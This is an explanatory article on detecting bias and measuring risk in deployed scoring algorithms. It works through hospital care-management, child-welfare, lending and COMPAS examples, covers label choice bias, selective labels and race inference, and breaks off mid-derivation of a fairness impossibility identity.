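# Detecting bias and measuring risk in deployed algorithms: error, harm and standards based on averages

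## What bias, harm and risk mean for an algorithm in use

Algorithmic bias is a systematic error, or an unfairness, in the results of a computer procedure that people use to make decisions about other people. Most of these procedures are fairly simple. They take facts already on file about a person and return a number, which someone then uses to decide, for example, whether a bank grants a loan, a hospital rings a patient, or a benefits office inspects a household's file. In the United States, about 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals reported using predictive software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the government survey brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Picking out high-risk outpatients for follow-up care was one of the two most common uses. About three-quarters (74%)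 of the hospitals with such software had evaluated at least some of their models for bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what each hospital meant by "bias", because the word has at least two meanings that do not always agree in practice, as does "risk".

### From a record to a decision

France's family-benefits offices, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households a month, and since January 2026 they have used a new scoring model to help choose which files staff should inspect. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model. One version has 17 inputs, including whether the household receives a top-up for low earners, whether it includes a child over 19, and whether anyone has recently started or stopped self-employed work. The agency left out sex, address and nationality. It fitted the model to 12,000 randomly selected files that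 staff had checked, 18% of which contained an overpayment of at least 600 euros running for at least six months. Such an overpayment is the model's *target*, the outcome it is meant to predict, and 18% is the *base rate*, the share of a group that has that outcome.

The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the score. Staff use the score to decide which households to inspect, and each inspection either finds an overpayment or does not.

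*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets out the general scheme. A person has visible attributes *x* and an outcome *y*, equal to 1 or 0, that is unknown at the time of the decision. The system computes a score *s*(*x*) and takes the action whenever *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the cut-off. The score is an estimate that can be more or less accurate, while the cut-off is a policy choice that no amount of data can settle. A hospital with room for 1,000 patients in a programme may simply set the cut-off at the thousandth-highest score. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the people who have the target outcome but also flags more who do not. The range of actions considered is also a choice. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that studies of pretrial tools usually allow only release or detention, although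 a court could also send text reminders or pay for childcare on the day of the hearing.

Two more rates describe how such a system affects a group. The *selection rate* is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. The *miss rate* is the share of people with the target outcome whom the algorithm fails to flag. Which decision is favourable depends on the use. When a hospital's tool flags patients for extra care, the error harms the people it misses. Because the Caf model flags households for inspection, its errors mainly harm those that staff inspect needlessly.

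### Two senses of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the gap between what a procedure gives on average and the true value. If a model predicts year after year that 30% of a clinic's patients will return within a month, and 25% do, its bias is five percentage points. This definition doesn't involve fairness, but in ordinary speech bias usually means unfair treatment of a person or group. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) covers both meanings by treating any bias as a deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same procedure can then be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. This approach is useful because it requires anyone who alleges bias to name the standard.

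Statistical bias can be harmless. Suppose a hospital group wants to estimate the readmission rate at a small clinic so that it can plan beds, but has records for only ten patients. If the true rate is 20%, the raw share among ten patients is an unbiased estimate, but it varies so much between sets of ten that its typical error is nearly 13 percentage points. The planner could instead take the midpoint between the raw share and the rate for the whole hospital group, say 24%. This estimate is biased, since it centres on 22%, but its typical error is under 7 points, and the bias gives no patient at the clinic grounds for complaint. Danks and London cite accepting some bias in return for much less scatter as a good reason to choose a biased estimator on purpose.

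An algorithm can also be unfair without being statistically biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example based on redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit by neighbourhood. A bank could score applicants on their neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are right on average for both groups, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. An inexperienced designer who forgot to include income could produce the same result without malice.

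*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) contains a more extreme version. In group A, everyone who is qualified for the loan receives a score of 1 and everyone else receives 0. Everyone in group B receives 0.5, and half of them are qualified. The average score in B equals the share who are qualified, so the statistical bias is zero. A cut-off of 0.7 for both groups then accepts every qualified person in A and no one in B.

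Better information would have fixed both of those lending systems, but it is less clear whether to call an algorithm biased when its predictions are already as good as they can be. The philosophy paper *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people will see no bias because the algorithm predicts repayment accurately, while others will see bias because that accuracy rests on past injustice and the lending widens the wealth gap. The paper argues that calling an algorithm biased in public life means demanding that somebody fix it, and that people may make this demand only where nobody could reasonably disagree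 with it. Mitchell and colleagues use the word more readily, and call the problem the second group sees "societal bias". They note that even perfectly measured crime data would contain it, because crime rates depend partly on how a society defines crime.

*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026), a guide for lawyers, states that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. If statistical bias means systematic error, the redlining bank is a counterexample. The primer uses the term more loosely, to include models too crude to capture important information, and that would cover the redlining bank. It would not cover the bank whose predictions are accurate, so that bank is still a counterexample unless one denies that there is anything discriminatory about it. A lawyer who relied on the primer's statement might therefore mistake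 a statistical test that finds no bias for proof that no discrimination had occurred.

*Disparity* is a neutral term for a difference between groups in some measured rate or average, whatever its cause. An auditor can establish a disparity from data, but calling it unfair requires a further argument about what the institution owes the people concerned.

### Loss, harm and two senses of risk

A *loss* is a number for how bad one outcome is for one person. The simplest scheme gives a missed patient a loss of 1 and everybody else a loss of 0. The losses that engineers use to train a model are often of another sort, such as the squared difference between the predicted value and the true one. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that a quantity like that measures error in prediction, and need not correspond to anything that happens to a human being.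 They keep the word "harm" for unwanted outcomes whose human cost passes some threshold. A badly chosen web advertisement is an error on their account, but not normally a harm. (Whether a given patient has suffered harm also depends on how that patient would have fared under the alternative decision, which is the idea of counterfactual harm.)

*Expected harm* is the average of the possible amounts of harm, each weighted by its probability. If a miss adds ten days to a patient's hospital stay with probability 0.3, and otherwise adds none, the expected harm of a miss is three days. No patient stays three extra days, since some stay ten and most stay none.

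Averaging across people introduces further assumptions, and Mitchell and colleagues identify two that matter here. The first is that each decision can be evaluated separately, which fails if refusing a loan to one member of a family makes it harder for another to repay. The second is that the same error is equally bad for everyone, so that refusing a loan for a degree counts the same as refusing a similar sum for a holiday home. Assigning a loss of 1 to every missed patient makes this second assumption, because it treats a person who goes without a routine telephone call the same as a person whose heart failure goes unnoticed.

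The mean is also only one way to summarise losses. A *risk measure* is any rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number, and the alternatives mentioned in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) include the median, the variance and the inter-quartile range. Holland and Tanabe see no reason to prefer the mean other than technical convenience and precedent. They also note that a good average can conceal, among other things, very poor results for under-represented groups. This can happen even when the data contain no record of ethnicity, gender or income.

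The word "risk" is used in three senses. In statistics, as Holland and Tanabe explain, a model's risk is its expected loss, a single average over whatever loss the designer chose. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, uses the word in this sense. In the phrase "risk score", Corbett-Davies and Goel mean only the probability of the outcome, without its severity.

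The contrast between the statistician and the engineer is not absolute, because many risk analysts also work with an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical senses of the word, one of which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. That usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of reactor safety and is now standard in many disciplines. These analysts average harm to people, however, while the statistician may be averaging prediction errors. An engineer who keeps probability and severity separate also retains information that is lost when the two are multiplied. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of losing one day and a 1 in 36,500 chance of losing a year both give an expected loss of a hundredth of a day, but few people would regard them as the same danger.

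Varshney and Alemzadeh add that safety involves uncertainty as well as risk. Using an average assumes that the distribution is known, or at least that a sample represents it, but the people a tool is used on may differ from those in the training data. An average also describes the long run, so a clinic that screens forty people a year may do much worse than the average even if the calculation is correct. A statistician who reports a low risk and an engineer who reports a high one may therefore both be right about the same tool.

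### A tool that meets its limit

Suppose a health system uses a tool to screen 10,000 people for a programme of extra care. Of these, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. A quarter of each group needs the care, so the base rate is 25% in both. Suppose also that doctors later examine everyone and establish who needed the care, which seldom happens in real deployments.

| | Screened | In need | Missed | Miss rate |
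|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,500 | 300 | 12% |

The health system allows the tool to miss at most 15% of the people in need. The tool misses 12%, so it complies. But a person in group B who needs care is twice as likely to go without it as a person in group A, and the miss rate for B is above 15%. If the tool had worked as well for B as it does for A, it would have missed 50 people in B instead of 100.

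A rule of this kind is a *mean-value standard*: a requirement that a system meets when an average, or a comparison of averages, stays within a limit. (The phrase is a plain description and not an official term.) The arithmetic shows how much room such a rule leaves. The overall miss rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by each group's share of the people in need:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

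With A's rate fixed at 10%, B's could climb to 35% before the overall rate reached the limit. A smaller group would have even less protection. If B made up only one in twenty of the people in need, the tool could miss every one of them and the overall rate would be 14.5%, still within the limit. An update could also lower the overall rate while making matters worse for B. If misses fell from 200 to 100 in A and rose from 100 to 150 in B, the overall rate would drop from 12% to 10%, but B's would rise from 20% to 30%.

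The average is still useful because it counts every missed person once, whichever group they belong to. Group A has twice as many missed people as group B. A health system that wants to leave as few people as possible without care has good reason to watch the total. But meeting a standard for the total does not show how the algorithm treats each group. As Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a system can be very accurate on average while discriminating against particular subpopulations.

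A separate limit for each group would expose the gap in this example, but it would still be a mean-value standard because B's 20% is an average over 500 people. The tool might miss 30 of the 300 who live near the hospital (10%) and 70 of the 200 who live far away (35%). Ferrara describes a related problem, in which a model can favour members of a group because of one feature and penalise them because of another. The two effects cancel in the group's average, but individuals still face a biased procedure.

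The figures in the table depend on earlier choices about which record to use as a proxy for need, how to define the groups, which rate to compare, how large a gap to attribute to chance, and how to keep checking the tool once it is in use. Judging the tool from those figures requires further choices about what counts as harm to a person, how to combine many harms into one number, and what limit to set on that number.

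## What the records show about outcomes and groups

In the running example, doctors examined all 10,000 people and established who needed care. Auditors of real systems seldom have such direct evidence. They work from whatever the institution recorded, such as bills, arrests, repayments and past decisions, and any fault in those records carries over into the audit.

### A perfect match with the wrong record

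Suppose a health system wants to predict how many days of nursing care each person will need next year. Nobody records need, so the system uses the days of care it billed for. Those days are the *label*, the recorded quantity that stands in for the target. In group A, the days billed equal the days needed. People in group B live farther from the clinics and get two fewer days of care than they need.

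If a label equals each person's need in group A but is two days below it in group B, a model that predicts the label perfectly has zero error against the label in both groups. Measured against need, its scores are two days too low for everyone in group B.

If the cut-off is ten days, someone in A qualifies for the programme with ten days of need, but someone in B must need twelve. Suppose 500 people in B need at least ten days, and 100 of them need only ten or eleven. The tool misses those 100, a miss rate of 20%. An auditor using the billing records would find 400 people in B with ten or more billed days, all flagged by the tool, and report a miss rate of zero.

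This fault is called *label choice bias*. A better model would not fix it, because the model already predicts its target perfectly. If the bills fell two days short for everybody, the health system could lower the cut-off to eight and still select the right people. When the bills fall short for only one group, the health system has to add two days back for that group. It cannot work out *d* from the bills, so someone has to measure need in another way, at least for a sample of people.

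### Spending in place of need

The best-known case is a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the tool's scores, inputs and label at a large academic hospital, more access than outside researchers usually get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

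The tool did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The researchers compared how much Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost and how ill they were. Costs were similar, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score. But Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were in worse health.

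The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year, which corresponds to *d* for this hospital. Lack of insurance does not explain the difference, since all these patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own behaviour may contribute, but their data do not separate these causes.

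In the study's most quoted result, a simulation that removed the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a working tool would have to predict.

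In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of a new label. They trained three models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the top 3% of patients under each.

| Label used in training | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
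| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, but made predictions of spending somewhat less accurate. This result is easy to confuse with the rise to 46.5%, which Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. A hospital that changed its label expecting that rise would probably see a smaller increase.

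Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black; 18.3% would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. But the count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, and it may understate need among Black patients because patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to receive a diagnosis. If it does, the true gap was larger than the study reported.

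### What followed

Within days, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, to stop using it or show there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they objected to "relying on historic spending" because White patients had had better access to care. UnitedHealth defended the product.

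Federal rules came later and are now less certain. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024, section 92.210). Health providers had to comply by May 2025. But the American College of Radiology, in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, noted that HHS had by then removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which left its plans for enforcement unclear. Another HHS rule, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact is an unequal effect on a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The change matters for cases like this one because a biased label can produce a large unequal effect in a tool whose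 designers left race out.

Some of the same researchers drew on their experience to write a manual for health organisations, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). They report that label choice bias was far more common in the systems they examined than poor accuracy for under-represented groups. They also argue that no automated check can find label choice bias, because a person first has to state what the algorithm ought to predict. They recommend retraining the algorithm on a label closer to that ideal, or suspending it if no such label exists.

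Later work has given auditors more evidence, but they still need human judgement. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels using small samples. In the health-cost case, it needed 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to identify the label with the least bias. AEquity can only choose among labels that somebody has already collected.

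*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test in which an auditor names one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation, and one impermissible outcome, such as race. The algorithm passes if its average loss is lower for every permissible outcome than for the impermissible one, after an adjustment that makes the losses comparable. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but not when it was race. Failing is inconclusive because a valid algorithm can also fail. The result also depends on which outcomes the auditor names. For example, a cost-prediction tool would probably predict cost better than race, so it would probably pass if the auditor accepted cost as a permissible outcome.

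An organisation that has to use a poor label may still be able to choose better inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

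They prove that leaving out an input *Z* reduces the average squared error on the target if, given the other inputs *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model is linear in *Z*. They tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, with models still trained to predict cost. A model with 128 inputs describing current health found more high-need patients than one with 150 inputs that included past spending and demographics. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The correlation with the target is usually unknown, so the designer has to argue for its sign from knowledge of policing or medicine.

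### A child-welfare model that predicted separations

A national government in Latin America uses a model to draw up monthly lists of children whose rights may be at risk. The auditing organisation Eticas examined the model in 2019 and 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published the report. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the findings without naming the country. Readers cannot check the figures against the original report, and the paper argues for more auditing, which is Eticas's business. Still, it provides rare detail about a system that scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources.

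Officials described the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the developers trained the model to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. They had tried five labels and chose this one because the model predicted it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, because there is no place for them, a judge decides otherwise, or the case never reaches the agency. The model therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble those who entered a programme in the past.

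The developers also reported an AUC of 0.94. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of true cases a model detects against its rate of false alarms as the cut-off changes. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated than to a randomly chosen child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

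A caseworker also needs to know how the model performs at the cut-off in use. The system suggests alerts for the top 5% of scores, and at that cut-off it detected 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would therefore be separated, and the system would issue 5,000 alerts. About 219 of those alerts (4.4%) would be correct, and the system would miss the other 81 separated children.

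The AUC measures how often the model ranks a child who was separated above one who was not, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are therefore not quite right that the rarity of separations inflates the AUC and makes it misleading. Rarity affects the share of alerts that are correct. If separations were ten times as common and the model ranked children equally well, about a third of its alerts would be correct and the AUC would still be 0.94. This does not change the practical advice that staff should be told the detection rate at the actual cut-off, and preferably also the share of alerts that are correct.

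Even the 73% figure refers to separations. Nobody knows what share of mistreated children the model identifies, because the label does not record mistreatment.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even a label that measures the right thing can be missing for many people. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This is called the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Missing outcomes are harder to notice in police records. A bank knows which applicants it refused, but the police record of someone who offended unobserved looks the same as that of someone who did nothing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

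Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same score. The bank lends to 600 of them, and 60 (10%) default. The other 400 might all have repaid or all have defaulted if they had received loans, so the default rate for all 1,000 could be from 6% to 46%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption or more data.

| Approach | What it requires | Default rate among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the observed outcomes | Nothing | 6% to 46% |
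| Treat refused applicants like accepted ones with the same records | The bank used no relevant information outside the records | 10% |
| Limit the hidden difference | Refused applicants default at one to two times the rate of accepted ones | 10% to 14% |
| Use a lenient officer who accepts 900 in 1,000, of whom 126 default | Applications reach officers at random | 12.6% to 22.6% |
| Lend to 40 refused applicants chosen at random, of whom 12 default | The bank will bear the losses | About 18% |

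The second approach is the most common and involves reweighting. If the bank accepts one in four applicants of a certain type, each accepted applicant of that type counts as four. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such weights with a model that predicts the outcome directly, so the estimate can still be accurate if one of the two is wrong. Neither the weights nor the model can correct for information that the bank used but did not record. The method also fails for types of applicant that the bank never accepts, because there is nobody to reweight.

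A judge who sees a defendant in court, or a loan officer who talks to an applicant, may well use such information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in this situation the data support only a range of answers. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on the influence of unrecorded information, and *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) derives the largest bias that a hidden factor of that strength could cause. The analyst must use judgement to set the limit. In the loan example, a limit of two seemed cautious, but the random sample later showed that refused applicants defaulted at three times the rate of accepted ones.

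Comparing officers can also help estimate how refused applicants would have fared, because a lenient officer's files contain outcomes for people a strict officer would have refused. This works only if the two officers see similar applicants. If one officer's branch serves a poorer district, differences in outcomes reflect the district's circumstances as well as the officers' habits.

Sometimes collecting the missing outcome would be unethical. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses experts' guesses about how the other patients would have fared to evaluate the model separately on those cases. This evaluation can be no better than the guesses, and it will reflect the treating doctors'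 assumptions if the experts share them.

Random sampling needs the fewest assumptions. For this reason, the French benefits agency fitted its model to randomly drawn files instead of files already under suspicion. Random sampling is expensive and intrusive, since staff inspect many households that they have no reason to suspect. An institution that can afford only a few extra observations can choose them using the method in *Hidden Tails* (2026), which ranks possible observations by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost.

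Selective labels are a particular problem when an auditor compares groups, because the default rate is less certain for a group that a bank refuses more often. Without assumptions about whether refused applicants would have defaulted, the range of possible default rates is as wide as the share of applicants refused. If the bank refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B, the range covers 20 percentage points for A and 60 for B.

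### When the records omit group membership

Designers often leave sensitive characteristics out of a model, hoping to make it fair. The developers of the child-welfare model excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than others. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the exclusion mainly prevented anyone from monitoring the gap using the model's own variables. They recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. Many lenders and employers have no record of race, so an auditor must ask people their race or infer it.

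The standard method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It begins with census tables that show how the people with each common surname divide by race and ethnicity. Next it places the person's address in a small census area and looks up what fraction of each group's national population lives there. It then combines the two using Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups).

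Suppose a person has a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% White, ignoring other groups. The person lives in an area that contains 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The calculation assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial group.

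An auditor can turn these probabilities into definite labels, for example by counting everyone above 50% as Black. Some labels will be wrong, and their effect on the measured disparity depends on who is mislabelled. Errors unrelated to the outcome shrink the measured gap. Suppose that 20% of the people labelled Black are White, and 10% of those labelled White are Black. Each group's average then includes people from the other group, and the measured gap is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the true one. A true difference of ten percentage points in approval rates would appear as seven. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.7 if a sample with self-reported race supplies the two error rates.

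*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives this formula for any error-prone yes-or-no label and adds two terms for errors that do depend on the outcome. In its example, a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not tended to miss remote jobs with long descriptions, and those jobs also paid more.

Something similar could easily happen with BISG. Black people who live in mostly White areas are more likely to be mislabelled, and they may also be richer than average. Imagine 1,000 Black applicants, of whom a bank approves 60%, and 10,000 White applicants, of whom it approves 70%. BISG correctly labels 800 of the Black applicants, whose approval rate is 55%, and labels the other 200 as White, with an approval rate of 80%. It labels every White applicant correctly. The measured rates are 55% and 70.2%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 15. Only 2% of the people labelled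 White are Black, and dividing the measured gap by 0.98 to correct for this would make the estimate slightly worse.

Auditors can avoid definite labels by using the probabilities as weights, so that a person with a 67% chance of being Black counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. This method has a different bias. For example, 100 applicants might share a surname and area, each with a 50% chance of being Black. If the bank approves 30 of the 50 Black applicants and 40 of the 50 White ones, weighting gives both groups an approval rate of 70% and hides the gap of 20 points. In general, weighting understates a disparity when people of the disadvantaged group also do worse than others with the same surname and area, as one would expect if the bank discriminated by race itself.

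An auditor can avoid assuming anything about these errors by calculating bounds, much as with the refused loan applicants. In the last example, the auditor knows only that 70 of the 100 applicants were approved and that 50 are Black. Since only 50 are White, at least 20 of those approved must be Black, so the approval rate for Black applicants lies between 40% and 100%, which is too wide a range to be useful. If 95 of the 100 were Black, the range would be 68% to 74%. These bounds are informative where surname and address predict a person's race almost with certainty, but much less so for mixed neighbourhoods and common names. Surveying even some applicants about their race would narrow the bounds, if those who answer resemble those who do not.

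## Comparing error rates between groups

If the label is sound, every outcome is recorded, and the auditor knows each person's group, comparing the groups is simple arithmetic. But there are several rates to compare, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters looked for a new arrest within two years and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". They published these counts:

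| | Low rating, no new arrest (TN) | Higher rating, no new arrest (FP) | Low rating, new arrest (FN) | Higher rating, new arrest (TP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The abbreviations stand for true negatives, false positives, false negatives and true positives. All the usual group comparisons come from these four numbers.

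| Rate | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | (TP + FN) ÷ everyone | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | (TN + FN) ÷ everyone | 41% | 65% |
| Miss rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 28% | 48% |
| False alarm rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |

The selection rate is the share of defendants who received a low rating, which is the favourable decision here. The *false alarm rate* is the share of people without the target outcome whom the tool flags. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

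Each rate matters to different people. The false alarm rate matters to defendants who will not commit another crime, because it is their chance of getting a higher-risk rating anyway. The miss rate matters to anyone a released defendant might hurt or, in the hospital example, to patients who need care. The PPV matters to a judge, who sees a defendant's rating but doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend. An auditor can calculate the selection rate on the day a tool goes into use, because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

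A judge who sees the score itself can ask for more than an equal PPV. A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | score = *s*, group A) = P(Y = 1 | score = *s*, group B), for every *s*.

A given COMPAS score indicated nearly the same risk for black and white defendants, but quite different risks for women and men. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants were arrested again. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half the women with a 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5.

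### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on predictive value. About 60% of defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended in both groups, so it argued that a judge could interpret the rating the same way for everyone. Northpointe called the gap in false alarms "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. It also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low by combining medium and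 high scores.

ProPublica replied that Northpointe had considered only the view of its customers, the judges, and that the tool looked very different to a defendant it had wrongly classed as a future criminal. ProPublica also noted in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that raising the cut-off to count only high scores made the disparity worse, and that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to have a high score.

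Some of ProPublica's other replies were weaker. It wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend, not of those rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 805 of 2,174 black defendants (37%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41%) did not reoffend, so the error rate ProPublica described was slightly higher for white defendants.

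ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black one, but in its own data 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating should change the odds of reoffending, and those odds were lower for white defendants to begin with.

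Its regression analysis is harder to dismiss. Even with prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating. But COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, so any of the others might explain the remaining gap, and the regression cannot show whether using those factors was fair.

A reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found an error in ProPublica's data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error makes the predictive values in the table above too high, but it barely affects the false alarm and miss rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

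### Why the rates cannot all match

No tool with imperfect predictions could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that follows from the four counts. Three of its ingredients are:

- *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (TP + FN) ÷ (FP + TN)
- (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = FP ÷ TP
- 1 − FNR = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Multiplying the three right-hand sides cancels TP and (TP + FN), and leaves FP ÷ (FP + TN), which is the false alarm rate. Therefore

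FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

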